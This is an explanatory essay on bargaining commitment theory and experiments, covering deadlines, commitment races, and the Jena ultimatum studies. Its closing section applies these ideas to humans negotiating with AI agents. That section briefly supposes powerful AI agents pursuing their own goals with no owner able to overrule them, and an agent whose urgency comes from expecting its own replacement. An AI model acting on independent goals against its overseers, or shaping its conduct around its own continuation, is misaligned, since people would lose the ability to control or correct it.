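The impatient side wants a deadline, which the patient side would rather avoid. A deadline has little effect if the two can extend it by agreement, because on the last evening both would rather keep talking than lose the surplus, and an extension would bring the patient side back to about 91. So the impatient side needs either a date that neither side can move, such as the close of a transfer window, or a visible commitment of its own to leave.

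Without one of these, "take it or leave it by Friday" is just another final offer that the rival can ignore. Suppose the patient side thinks there is a probability b that the talks will really end on Friday. By refusing, it can expect 90.8·(1 − b), so the most the impatient side can get is

100 − 90.8·(1 − b).

If the rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the talks will end, the impatient side can get about 18 percent of the surplus. To get half, it needs the rival to think the chance is 45 percent. If it demands half when the rival thinks the chance is only 10 percent, the rival refuses. The surplus is then lost if the deadline is real, and the rival discovers the bluff if it isn't.

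Özyurt (2015), in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, models a negotiator who can threaten both to stop making concessions and to leave. The threats are credible because some obstinate people really would carry them out, and a flexible negotiator can imitate them. Giving one side the option of an endogenous deadline, one that arises from the bargaining itself, makes the agreement unique and efficient. It also shifts bargaining power towards that side, which helps an impatient negotiator as long as the rival does not have the same option.

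Ekmekci and Zhang (2025), in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, reach a less encouraging conclusion about a different kind of ultimatum. In their model, a bargainer can challenge her rival to give in or let a court, an arbitrator or a war settle the dispute. The outcome of that settlement depends on whether each side's claim is justified, which only that side knows. A bargainer with a justified claim issues the ultimatum whenever she gets the chance, but one without a justified claim can also issue it as a bluff.

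The option to issue an ultimatum can hurt a bargainer, because if she could have issued one and didn't, her rival infers that her claim is probably weak. She can still benefit from the option when she starts with a middling reputation, but not when justified claims are very rare. In that case, with a rich set of possible demands, the option makes no difference if opportunities to use it arise at a lower rate than her discount rate. If they arise at a higher rate, she gets what she would get if that rate were her discount rate. In the running example, a patient side that had such an opportunity every ten years on average would bargain as if its discount rate were 0.10, and its share would fall from 91 to 50. If only the impatient side had the option, and could use it once a year on average, its share would fall from 9.1 to 1.

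## When both sides commit to incompatible demands

An impatient side that can bind itself to a demand usually faces a rival that can do the same. The two may then lose the whole surplus by committing to incompatible demands, which add up to more than there is to divide.

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) gave the first formal account of why rational bargainers may commit to incompatible demands even though both sides can foresee this outcome.

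### Learning too late that retreat is impossible

In Crawford's model, two sides decide at the same time whether to attempt a commitment and what share to demand. Each side learns only afterwards how much it would lose by backing down, and neither learns how much the other would lose. A minister who makes a public demand is in this position if she can't tell whether she can still drop it until the public reacts. If the demands are incompatible, each side either sticks to its own or backs down. If both stick, they lose the surplus.

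Crawford found the model too hard to solve when the cost of backing down could take any value, so he concentrated on a version where the cost is either zero or so high that no offer would make backing down worthwhile. The probability of the high cost is q.

Dutta reproduces the result in a simpler version, where if both sides back down, they split the difference between their demands. Suppose q is 20 percent and each side plans to demand 50, but one considers demanding 60 instead.

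| Who can back down | Probability | Effect on the side that demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Only its rival | 16% | gains 10 |
| Both sides | 64% | gains 5 |
| Only the side itself | 16% | no change |
| Neither side | 4% | loses 50 |

The larger demand yields 2.8 more on average, so the even split is not an equilibrium. Dutta shows that when q is below one half, a similar deviation rules out every pair of compatible demands as an equilibrium. Any equilibrium therefore has some risk of impasse.

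In the equilibrium that Dutta constructs, each side demands (1 + q)/2 of the surplus and the talks fail with probability q². When q is 20 percent, both sides demand 60 percent of the surplus and 4 percent of negotiations fail. When q is 90 percent, both demand 95 percent and 81 percent of negotiations fail. Even then, neither side would gain by giving way in advance, because it would receive only the 5 percent its rival leaves, while demanding 95 percent yields 9.5 percent on average.

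When q is high, however, the sides may also settle on compatible demands. If q is 80 percent, raising a demand from 50 to 60 lowers a side's average payoff by about 30, because the clash would usually end in impasse. Impasse is therefore hardest to rule out when commitments seldom hold, although each clash is then less likely to lead to one.

### When every attempt succeeds

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reach a harsher conclusion using a model with no hidden information. Each side either stays flexible or pays a small cost to commit to a share. If only one side commits, the other takes whatever is left. If both stay flexible, they divide the surplus as they would without commitments, with about 9 for the impatient side and 91 for the patient one in the running example. If they make incompatible commitments, both get nothing.

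Ellingsen and Miettinen solve the game by iterated strict dominance. They delete every choice that is worse than some other choice no matter what the rival does, then repeat this with the choices that remain. Pei (2025) sets out the two steps in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*.

1. Neither side commits to its usual share or less, because staying flexible would bring it at least as much and save the cost. If the patient side commits at all, it therefore demands more than 91.
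2. Neither side commits to anything short of the whole surplus. Suppose the impatient side considers demanding 60. It could instead demand everything with a probability of 60 percent and otherwise stay flexible. Against a flexible rival, this gamble brings in 60 on average from the demand and another 3.6 from the times it stays flexible. Against a committed rival, a demand for 60 is certain to fail, and the gamble at least saves the cost 40 percent of the time.

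Each side is left with the choice to stay flexible or commit to demanding everything, and three outcomes are possible. The patient side may take the whole surplus from a flexible rival, or the impatient side may do so. In the third outcome, both sides choose at random, each committing just often enough to make the other indifferent between committing and staying flexible.

If committing costs 1 in the running example, the impatient side must stay flexible 11 percent of the time in this third outcome. The patient side can gain only 9 by taking everything, so committing is worthwhile only if its rival is flexible at least that often. The impatient side can gain 91, so it is willing to commit even if the patient side stays flexible only 1 percent of the time. The talks fail about 88 percent of the time, and on average the patient side gets 10 and the impatient side 0.1. Failure is even more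 common when committing costs less. At a cost of 0.1, nearly 99 percent of negotiations fail.

The theory does not determine which of the three outcomes will occur. Each side would like to be the only one committed, which can lead to a commitment race, a contest to commit first. In a working paper, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) conclude that the sides cannot reach an efficient compromise even if they can pay each other, and that the only alternative to costly conflict is a relationship in which one party has nearly all the authority.

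A higher commitment cost can help the impatient side. If committing costs either side 10, the patient side never does it, because it already expects most of the surplus and would pay 10 to gain at most 9. The impatient side can then commit to taking everything and keep 90 after the cost. Ellingsen and Miettinen assume a low cost, so their results don't cover this case, but it follows from the same payoffs.

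### When attempts can fail

Many attempts at commitment fail for reasons the bargainer can't control. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, give the example of a country that enters climate talks insisting that each country's measures be proportional to its net emissions per head. If new research then shows that its own emissions are much higher than expected, its negotiators have more room to give way.

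Let q now be the probability that an attempt succeeds. Even a side that expects its rival to demand everything has a reason to do the same, because the rival's attempt may fail. If attempts cost little enough, both sides make one. Ellingsen and Miettinen show that only one outcome then remains, in which both sides demand the entire surplus and the talks fail with probability q².

The paper does not ask what such a contest does for an impatient side, but its payoffs make this easy to calculate. The impatient side gets 100 if only its own attempt succeeds, nothing if the patient side's succeeds, and 9 if both fail. With a negligible cost of committing, its average result is

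100·q·(1 − q) + 9·(1 − q)².

This is more than 9 whenever q is below 82/91, or about 0.9.

| Probability that an attempt succeeds | Probability of impasse | Impatient side's average | Patient side's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 0% | 9 | 91 |
| 10% | 1% | 16 | 83 |
| 45% | 20% | 27 | 52 |
| 70% | 49% | 22 | 29 |
| 90% | 81% | 9 | 10 |
| 95% | 90% | 5 | 5 |

The patient side does worse than in ordinary bargaining in every row of the table. The impatient side does best when commitment attempts succeed about 45 percent of the time. It then gets three times what it would in ordinary bargaining, although the two sides together lose a fifth of the surplus. When attempts succeed 70 percent of the time, the two sides lose nearly half the surplus, but the impatient side still gets more than twice its ordinary amount.

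The patient side can't prevent this by staying flexible. If commitment attempts succeed half the time and only the impatient side makes one, the patient side gets 45.5 on average. It gets 47.8 on average if it makes an attempt too.

The impatient side gains because it has so little to lose. Suppose it would get a fraction s of the surplus in ordinary bargaining. The contest is then better for it whenever

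q < (1 − 2·s)/(1 − s).

A side that would otherwise get a quarter of the surplus gains from a contest if q is below two-thirds, and a side that would get half never gains. If the rival were so patient that the impatient side could expect only 1 percent, the limit on q would be about 0.99, and the impatient side would prefer a contest to ordinary bargaining even if the contest destroyed almost the whole surplus. A very patient rival is therefore the most likely to face such a contest.

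If attempts to commit succeed half the time, the contest would bring the impatient side only about 27 and the patient side about 48, so both would prefer a deal that gave them 40 and 60. But if they only promised to split it that way, each side would still have a reason to commit, because it could hope to take everything. They would have to sign the deal before either could commit. If they could do that, the prospect of a contest would work like an outside option for the impatient side, and the patient side would have to offer it at least 27.

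Unequal chances of success also matter. If q1 is the impatient side's chance and q2 the patient side's, the impatient side's average becomes

(1 − q2)·(9 + 91·q1).

If the less patient side's attempts to commit always succeed, it gains from the contest as long as its rival's attempts succeed less than 91 percent of the time. If its own attempts succeed only 20 percent of the time, it gains only if its rival's succeed less than 67 percent of the time.

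### A prisoner's dilemma between equals

Two equally patient sides, by contrast, would both prefer to avoid a contest, but each does better by committing, regardless of what the other does. The table compares such a pair with the running example, assuming that attempts to commit cost nothing and succeed half the time. Each cell gives the first side's average result, then the second's.

| Who attempts to commit | Equally patient sides | Impatient side, patient side |
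|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50, 50 | 9, 91 |
| Only the first side | 75, 25 | 54.5, 45.5 |
| Only the second side | 25, 75 | 4.5, 95.5 |
| Both | 37.5, 37.5 | 27.3, 47.8 |

The equally patient pair faces a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had shown restraint. Negotiators with similar penalties for backing down face the same dilemma in Leventoğlu and Tarar's 2005 model of public demands.

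In a crisis between states, incompatible demands can lead to a much larger loss than a missed deal. Tarar and Leventoǧlu find in their 2009 model that war becomes an equilibrium outcome when both leaders use public commitments for leverage. They see this as a reason to negotiate in secret, where no audience can punish either leader for backing down.

Secrecy would help both sides in the equally patient pair. In the running example, it would protect the patient side and return the impatient side to 9. A proposal to keep the talks private or avoid public demands may therefore sound neutral even though it benefits the patient side at the impatient side's expense.

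### When a clash only causes delay

The break-even figure of 0.9 depends on the assumption that a clash destroys the surplus for good. Losing the surplus hurts the patient side more because it has more to lose. If the clash only delays agreement, the patient side can tolerate the wait.

In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) model commitments that last for a while and then decay at random. A side that has lost its commitment can make a new one. Both sides begin by committing to incompatible demands, then wait in a war of attrition until one side's commitment decays, at which point they agree. On average, negotiators get a larger share if they are more patient, more strongly committed or less averse to risk. The terms are more equal when commitments decay faster.

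A simplified version in continuous time, which is not the published model, shows how patience and durability combine. Let W1 and W2 be what the contest is worth to each side as a fraction of the surplus, r1 and r2 the discount rates, and m1 and m2 the rates at which the two sides' commitments decay. A side that loses its commitment could make a new one and resume the contest, so it concedes only if the rival's demand leaves it at least W. The rival can therefore demand everything above that. For side 1, the yearly loss from waiting has to balance the chance that side 2's commitment decays, multiplied by what side 1 would then gain:

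r1·W1 = m2·(1 − W1 − W2)

r2·W2 = m1·(1 − W1 − W2)

Dividing one by the other gives

W2/W1 = (r1/r2)·(m1/m2).

If both sides' commitments last equally long, the decay rates cancel out and only patience matters. With discount rates of 0.10 and 0.01 and commitments that last ten years on average, the impatient side demands 16.7 and the patient side 91.7. One of them gives in after about five years on average. Allowing for the delay, the contest is worth 8.3 to the impatient side and 83 to the patient one, less than the 9.1 and 90.9 they would have received under the ordinary division.

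The impatient side gets as much as its rival only if its commitments last ten times as long. If its commitments last ten years on average and the patient side's last one year, the contest is worth about 48 to each side.

Whether commitment tactics help an impatient side therefore depends on what happens after both sides commit to incompatible demands. If they are negotiating a contract that would go to someone else if the talks failed, the impatient side can gain even if both are equally good at committing. It gains in a dispute that can resume next year only if its commitments last longer than its rival's.

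### Demands that weaken themselves

In work on uncertain commitment, Dutta disputes the claim that impasse follows so easily. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, an attempt to commit is equally likely to succeed whether a side demands 51 or 100. If the attempt fails, that side has to give way whatever its rival does. Dutta can easily think of things that would force a bargainer to stick to a demand, but not of anything that would force one to back down regardless of the rival's choice. If both sides are free to retreat and one is about to, the other should hold firm.

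In Dutta's model, both sides learn each other's costs of backing down before choosing whether to stick to their demands. Dutta considers this realistic for public disputes and gives the example of the Indian activist Anna Hazare, who demanded an anti-corruption law that the government opposed. When the two sides took their positions, nobody knew which of them the public would support. Rallies, opinion polls and news reports soon showed that Hazare's support was unprecedented. Hazare would have lost credibility with a huge following if he had retreated, and the government had less to lose, so it backed down.

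Suppose two sides are dividing a surplus of 100, and one demands 70 while the other demands 50. Both would face the same cost of conceding, which could be anything from zero to more than 100. The side demanding 70 would get 50 minus the cost if it conceded, and the side demanding 50 would get 30 minus the cost. There are three cases, depending on the size of the cost.

- Above 50, neither side can afford to concede, and the talks fail.
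- Between 30 and 50, only the side that demanded 70 can afford it, so that side concedes.
- Below 30, either could afford it, and each would like the other to do it.

If both sides know the cost exactly, either could end up conceding when it is below 30. Dutta removes this ambiguity by letting each side observe the cost with a slight error. A side that observes 29 must consider that its rival may have observed 31. At 31 the side that demanded 50 certainly sticks to its demand, so the side that demanded 70 should concede at 29 too. Repeating the argument for ever lower observations shows that if either side concedes, it is the one with the larger demand.

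That side would have done better to demand 50 at the start and avoid the penalty. Each side therefore wants to make the smaller of two incompatible demands, and no such pair can last. Dutta proves that if the sides face the same uncertain cost and do not choose their demands at random, the talks never fail.

When the two costs are independent, agreement is less certain. Dutta rules out impasse if high costs are at least as likely as they would be under a uniform distribution, where every cost is equally likely. An even split is then one possible equilibrium. If low costs are more likely than that, the two sides may fail to agree.

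Under these conditions neither side can successfully demand everything, because a rival left with nothing would stick to its own demand. This undermines the contest in the running example, where both sides demand the whole surplus. But because failure still ends the talks for good in Dutta's model, patience doesn't matter there either, and an impatient side could get half without any contest.

The original result returns if the penalty for backing down is either zero or prohibitive. Dutta finds that both sides can then demand everything in equilibrium and fail to agree with probability q², even if they know in advance that they will face identical penalties. The danger is therefore greatest with commitments that hold completely or not at all, such as a delegate's orders that nobody can change in time. Public demands are safer in this respect because the penalty for dropping them can take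 many values and both sides can usually observe roughly how large it is.

### Repeated deals and larger groups

Sides that expect to bargain again may have another reason to moderate their demands. In Pei's own model, two equally patient sides divide a new surplus every period. Whenever both stay flexible, they repeat their last division, so a side that accepts a bad deal sets a precedent for the next one.

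In a single negotiation, neither side has reason to commit to half, because committing has a cost and gains no more than staying flexible. When deals set precedents, committing to half protects a side from a rival who would otherwise be tempted to demand everything and secure a favourable precedent as well. Pei shows that when both sides are very patient and the cost of committing is very small, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every period and seldom clash. The game has other equilibria, and the result offers little reassurance to a side that cares much less than its rival about future deals.

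Miettinen and Vanberg compare voting rules in groups of three or more. At the start of each round, every member may try to commit to rejecting any offer below a chosen minimum, and each attempt succeeds with the same probability. A randomly chosen member then proposes how to divide the surplus. The proposer's own commitment lapses, since it could not help her.

Suppose three members must agree unanimously, attempts to commit succeed half the time and everyone has a discount factor of 0.90. In one equilibrium, each member tries to commit to about 42 of the 100. Both responders succeed a quarter of the time, and meeting both demands would then leave the proposer only 16. She can expect 29 by waiting, so she lets the round fail. An equilibrium with delay always exists under unanimity. With three members, an equilibrium without delay exists only if attempts succeed at least half the time.

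Delay gets worse as the group grows. In the most aggressive symmetric equilibrium, a round ends in agreement only if at most one responder remains committed. With ten members and the same chance of success, the group reaches agreement in about 2 percent of rounds. Miettinen and Vanberg conclude that unanimity is most harmful when a group is large and meets rarely. Finland's and Sweden's bids to join NATO required every member's consent, and they mention Turkey's position on those bids as an apparent case of aggressive commitment.

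The problem disappears if the group can go ahead without one of its members, even if it needs all the others. A proposer then leaves out whoever demands too much, so the members undercut one another until none commits to more than she could expect by waiting. They agree in the first round. Bargaining between two sides requires unanimity unless one side can turn to someone else. An impatient side that is only one of several possible partners should therefore expect to lose the deal if it commits aggressively.

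## What experiments on commitment found

In line with theory, people in laboratory experiments get more when they can commit. But they usually ask for about half, whereas the theory predicts that they will demand nearly everything and that two people who can both commit will often fail to reach a deal.

### Demands made before a single offer

The most direct test comes from Chlass and Miettinen, who had 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargain in pairs over 12 euros. The pairs played the ultimatum game, in which a proposer makes one offer and a responder accepts or refuses it. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new partner every round.

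A third of the students played without commitments. The responder chose the smallest offer she would accept, and the proposer made his offer without seeing her choice. In the second version, the proposer saw the responder's minimum before making his offer, and the computer enforced it. In the third version, both players simultaneously committed to the smallest share they would accept before the offer was made, and each then saw the other's commitment.

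If the students cared only about money, the proposer would keep everything in the first version. In the second version, the responder would demand 10, which leaves the proposer no worse off than an impasse would. When both can commit, any two demands of the right size that add up to 12 form an equilibrium. But as in Miettinen and Perea's model, the proposer gains nothing by committing, so Chlass and Miettinen predicted that he would not commit and that the responder would again demand 10.

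| Who could commit | Predicted split (proposer, responder) | Behaviour in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12, 0 | About 80 percent of proposers tried to keep 7 euros or more |
| The responder | 2, 10 | About 80 percent of responders demanded 5 or 6 euros |
| Both | 2, 10 | Almost everyone on both sides demanded 5 or 6 euros |

No responder demanded 10, although seven proposers in the version without commitments tried to keep that much or more. The paper's statistical estimate of the responders' average commitment is 6.4 euros. It treats a demand of 6 as lying somewhere between 6 and 7, so the plain average was probably closer to 6.

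By the last round, responders who could commit still earned about 2.3 or 2.4 euros more than those who could not. Proposers earned about the same in all three versions, because with commitments they gave up more in each deal but lost fewer deals. Agreement was 21 to 26 percentage points more likely with commitments. Each extra deal was worth 10 euros to the pair, so commitments added 2.1 to 2.6 euros per pair on average, which is about what responders gained.

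Chlass and Miettinen conclude that responders used their power less aggressively than proposers used theirs in the ordinary ultimatum game. That is true of shares of the 12 euros, but the surplus is only 10 euros because the proposer gets 2 without a deal. A responder who received 6 euros got 60 percent of the surplus. Proposers in the ordinary game offered about 40 percent of the 12 euros on average, which would leave them 7.2 euros. That is 5.2 more than they would get without a deal, or 52 percent of the surplus. By this measure, responders gained at least as much from their advantage as proposers did, though both got far less than predicted.

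### Why the demands stopped at half

A preference for equal shares would explain why responders asked for 6 euros, but not why proposers in the ordinary game departed further from an even split. Another possibility is that people try to earn the most money but make mistakes, and make them less often when they would lose more money. That fits the responders' demands but not the choices of proposers who committed to half when they could have waited, since waiting was safer against a partner who might demand too much.

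Chlass and Miettinen think reciprocity fits better. In the model they use, a bargainer becomes spiteful when the other side's move has made an equal split impossible. For example, a spiteful person might count each euro the other side receives as a loss of two-thirds of a euro.

A proposer who faces a demand for 7 can keep 5, but the rival's 7 feels like a loss of 4.67, which leaves him with 0.33. That is less than the 2 he gets from an impasse, so he lets the deal fail. He accepts a demand for 6 because it leaves an equal split available and provokes no spite. The same weight on spite also explains the ordinary game, where a responder who is offered 4 is just willing to accept, so the proposer can keep 8. However, Chlass and Miettinen chose this weight because it matched the data.

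Their other favoured explanation is that people care how many real choices each side has. An ordinary proposer can choose among many offers, while the responder can only accept or refuse. A responder's commitment narrows the proposer's choices, so the responder may feel less need to refuse a low offer, and a modest demand still leaves the proposer some freedom. After the experiment, the students also took a test of moral reasoning. Responders who relied more on arguments about equal rights insisted on larger minimum offers in the ordinary game, as this explanation predicts. The evidence is mixed, though, because proposers who relied more on these arguments demanded more for themselves at first, and this effect reversed only at the very end.

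### How firmly people bind themselves

The computer in Jena enforced whatever commitment the students chose, so they could not make a weak one. Chen, Wang and Zong (2023), in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, let responders choose both a minimum offer and a penalty for accepting less. As with the forfeit in Schelling's house sale, the penalty has to be large enough, and a demand for 50 is fully credible only with a penalty of 50 or more.

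Fewer than 40 percent of responders chose a high enough penalty, even though proposers conceded more often and offered more when responders did so. Women and people who disliked unequal outcomes were more likely to choose a weak commitment.

Many responders who could have bound themselves at no immediate cost chose a penalty low enough that they could still back down. To test whether they did this for fear of a clash, Chen and colleagues told some responders the smallest share their proposer would accept. The results suggested that responders were not choosing weak commitments to leave more room for a deal.

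People may also need practice to see the tactic's advantage. In an experiment in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009), one player in a simple bargaining game could commit to not seeing the other's demand. Schelling saw the same advantage in being unreachable by letter. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* reports that subjects learned to choose ignorance, but only after a substantial time.

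Delegation gave clearer results in an experiment that Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy published in 2001. Delegates played the ultimatum game for one of the sides, under incentives that the other side could see. According to Chlass and Miettinen's summary, the delegate benefited the side that sent one, whether proposer or responder. The experiment did not test what happens when both sides commit at once, so it does not show how two inflexible delegates would fare against each other.

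### Whether commitments cause impasse

When both sides could commit in the Jena experiment, nearly all pairs in the later rounds reached a deal. Committing was free and always worked, so it was an equilibrium for both sides to demand half, and the theory also predicted full agreement. The result therefore does not refute Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, where the small cost of committing rules out a demand for half.

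The students also had time to settle on half. When both sides could commit, the rate of agreement rose by about 2 percentage points per round as the students learned each other's demands. Two strangers who negotiate only once lack that experience, like the students in the first round.

A 2014 model by Kai Konrad and Marcel Thum predicts that when two parties negotiate over a public good and neither knows the other's cost of contributing, a commitment by one side makes agreement less likely. *To Commit or not to Commit?* (Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann, 2014) tested this prediction in the laboratory. The effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for people who were not simply maximizing their own payoffs.

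In *That's my final offer! Bargaining behavior with costly delay and credible commitment*, Swope, Cadigan and Schmitt (2014) found some evidence of the opposite. Proposers who could commit earned more, but more negotiations may have failed as a result, which reduced the total gain. Bargainers could also commit credibly in Chlass and Miettinen's experiments, so credible commitment alone does not lead to either outcome. One likely reason for the difference is that the students in Jena had an obvious demand to settle on, while a proposer who must satisfy several people has no equally obvious one.

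### Stubborn opponents and late agreements

In models of reputation, flexible people imitate bargainers who never give way. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested this by introducing computer players that stuck to a fixed demand. Each subject announced a demand and, if the two demands were incompatible, decided how long to hold out. Subjects knew how likely they were to face a computer and how it would behave, but not whether they were facing one.

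As the theory predicts, people copied the computers. Send and Serena (2022) note in *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining* that human demands for 20 rose substantially once the experimenters introduced a computer that demanded 20. Some subjects instead opened by offering the 20 that such a computer demanded. But many asked for half, and those who held out did so for longer than Abreu and Gul's model predicts. The results support the idea that people see the value of looking stubborn, but give less support to the model's account of how much they lose by holding out.

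In a later experiment with the same basic design, Tom-Reiel Heggedal, Leif Helland and Magnus Knutsen gave subjects an outside option. In theory, nobody will pretend to be stubborn against a rival who would respond by leaving. Fanning and Wolitzky report that subjects imitated aggressive computers less often, but the talks were no more efficient because people used their outside options too often.

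Stubbornness can appear without computers if people share an idea of what is fair. Jack Fanning and Andrew Kloosterman had one subject in each pair make all the offers, with no limit on the number of rounds. In theory, the subject making the offers takes everything from a rival who is known to be flexible. In the experiment, most pairs agreed almost immediately on something close to an even split. Ultimatum games, which allow only one offer, gave less equal results.

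The right to make every offer was worth very little against people who might insist on fairness. This is close to what Myerson's argument implies if some responders will accept nothing less than half. The proposer cannot tell who they are, so a responder who can wait for another offer has a reason to imitate them. With only one offer, a flexible responder has no such reason, because no better offer can follow a refusal.

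Data from real sales are less favourable to stubbornness. Send and Serena examined 6.7 million exchanges on eBay in which a buyer made a counteroffer and the seller replied. In about 1.3 percent of them, the seller repeated the original asking price. These exchanges were less likely to end in a sale, and when they did, the price was not significantly different.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of insistence, because sellers were most likely to insist when the buyer's counteroffer was either very low or close to the asking price. Repeating a price is also not a commitment, since the seller can still lower it, and a buyer can often find a similar item elsewhere. Still, there is no sign in these figures that insistence alone raises the price.

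Experiments on deadlines support the prediction that people settle late. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf (1979) asked pairs to divide the chances of winning a prize before time ran out, while exchanging offers and messages by computer. Most agreed shortly before the deadline, and some never did. When the prizes were equal, every pair split the chances evenly. When one player's prize was three times as large as the other's, most pairs settled on or near either equal chances of winning or a 75 percent chance for the player with the smaller prize, which gave both the same expected winnings. Fanning and Wolitzky suggest that people may commit to a demand partly because they consider it fair, and with unequal prizes each player could defend a different demand as fair.

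### Commitment against patience

The Jena experiment shows that a commitment can offset the power to make a final offer. It doesn't show whether a commitment can offset patience, because an ultimatum game ends after one offer and patience gives neither side an advantage. Testing that requires a game with several rounds in which delay hurts one side more than the other.

Patience on its own has a small effect in the laboratory. Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, had subjects make alternating offers in a single session. Each refusal postponed one side's payment by a week and the other's by a month, and both sides knew this. The side with the shorter delay did better, as Rubinstein's theory predicts, but the average effects were below 3.5 percent of the amount at stake. About half of opening proposals were even splits.

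Kim and colleagues found that the length of each side's delays had only a small effect, but the theory would not have predicted a large one in their experiment. To keep talks from going on indefinitely, they gave every refusal a 25 percent chance of ending them, which made both sides less willing to wait. Suppose that people value money a month away at 95 percent of money now. By a rough calculation from Rubinstein's formula, without this risk a first proposer with weekly delays would get 82 percent against a rival with monthly delays, and a first proposer with monthly delays would get 19 percent against a rival with weekly delays. With the risk, these shares become 61 and 55 percent. The small observed effect is therefore weaker evidence against the theory than it appears.

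Earlier experiments usually simulated impatience by shrinking the sum to be divided after each refusal, and paid everyone at the end of the session. According to Kim and colleagues, the only other bargaining experiment that delayed payments was Paola Manzini's in 2001. She measured each subject's discount factor and showed it to the opponent before a two-round game. Opening offers were essentially unrelated to these discount factors.

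Kim and colleagues also found that a delay can help the person who faces it. In one treatment, each refusal delayed both sides' payment by a week, but one side had to wait an extra week whatever happened. That side did better. People mind a week's delay more when they could have the money today than when they must already wait a week. When neither side could be paid immediately, the advantage of weekly over monthly delays was no longer significant.

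The experimenters assigned these delays at random, so no bargainer chose them as a tactic. But the result suggests that an impatient bargainer might gain by arranging beforehand to receive any payment late. She could still accept a low offer, but immediate payment would no longer tempt her to do so. The arrangement would help only if her rival knew about it and her impatience came from wanting money at once rather than from a steady discount rate.

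Swope and colleagues come closest to testing commitment against a rival's patience. Their experiments included both equal and unequal costs of delay, and proposers could credibly commit to an offer. Standard theory predicted no benefit, but proposers who committed earned more, particularly when one proposer needed the agreement of several responders. A developer who must buy every plot on a street is in this position, and each owner can hope to get more by selling last.

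Such owners have a reason to wait even if they are not especially patient. *A Laboratory Study of Holdout and Efficiency in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues) found that responders who held out in this type of negotiation did better on average. Both sides opened less aggressively when delay was costly.

Swope and colleagues explain their results by assuming two kinds of responder. Sincere responders have a fixed minimum and accept anything above it, while strategic ones refuse early offers because they expect better ones. If a proposer commits early to one offer, strategic responders have no reason to wait. This is how a permanent demand overcomes a patient rival, and it seems to have worked here with real people.

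However, the finding concerns committers in general and does not show how much of a rival's patience advantage a less patient bargainer can offset by committing. A cleaner test would give two bargainers unequal delay costs and let only the less patient one commit. No such experiment appears to exist. The test would also need conditions in which patience is worth much more than 3.5 percent, since otherwise there would be little advantage to offset.

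### Small stakes and student bargainers

The participants in Jena played for small stakes, taking home a median of 11 euros. A proposer who let the deal fail after a demand for 7 euros gave up 3 euros to punish someone he would never meet again. If the same share of a house price or a year's wages were at stake, he might accept the demand, and aggressive demands would then earn more than they did in the laboratory. But he might also resent the demand more, so the results could either understate or overstate how well aggressive demands work when the stakes are high.

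Failed negotiations outside the lab often hurt other people too, as when a strike closes a hospital. Theory predicts that responders in an ultimatum game will accept even small offers. In an experiment by Schmitt, Shupp and colleagues, described in *Pre-Commitment and Personality*, responders came closer to that prediction when a refusal also penalized a third player, whom the researchers called a hostage. A negotiator who feels responsible for bystanders may therefore be easier to push than a student who risks only her own payment.

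Commitments were also credible largely because of how the experiments were set up. In Jena, the software showed a player's demand on the other player's screen and made it impossible to withdraw. Outside the laboratory, a bargainer has to find a way to bind herself and then convince a rival who has good reason to doubt her. Chen and colleagues left it to the responders to bind themselves, and most did not.

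The modest demands may also reflect the opponents as much as those who made them. In the reciprocity model, a proposer who feels no spite accepts any demand up to 10 euros, so a responder who knew she was facing such a proposer should demand 10 euros. But the students knew they were facing other students, many of whom would have refused that demand.

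## Whether humans could make commitments that a patient AI agent believes

An AI agent is a software system that acts for someone without step-by-step direction. Many run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Unlike the students in Jena, such an agent might accept any offer better than no deal. A person who could bind herself to a demand, and get the agent to believe it, might then get much more than half.

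From here on, the AI agent is the patient side of the running example and the human is the impatient side. This assumes that the agent loses less from delay, which is plausible in some markets. Liang and Xu (2026) mention in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart uses agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. A retailer in thousands of talks loses little if one drags on, while a small supplier may need the order this month.

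An agent can also bargain more patiently than its owner would. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models, and in most of them the models' instructions included discount factors. The experimental design could explain some of the variation in how the surplus was divided, and the discount factors accounted for 90 percent of that explainable variation. A firm can write any discount factor into its agent's instructions, regardless of how much delay costs the firm.

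The assumption that the AI agent is more patient can also be wrong. An agent that expected its developer to replace it within a year, and cared about what happened before then, might be in more of a hurry than the human.

Two situations need separate treatment. In the ordinary one, a person or firm negotiates with a company's AI agent. Courts can enforce contracts against both sides, and the company can overrule its agent. In the hypothetical one, humanity as a whole bargains with powerful AI agents that have their own goals. There is no owner to appeal to, and no court has authority over both sides.

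### How long human pledges last

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge.

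In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier policy applied regardless of what other developers did, and says it cannot commit unilaterally to the safeguards it now recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot yet argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

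Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was that if it paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also cites slow government action and the difficulty of telling whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", which is how Odysseus committed himself before he heard the Sirens.

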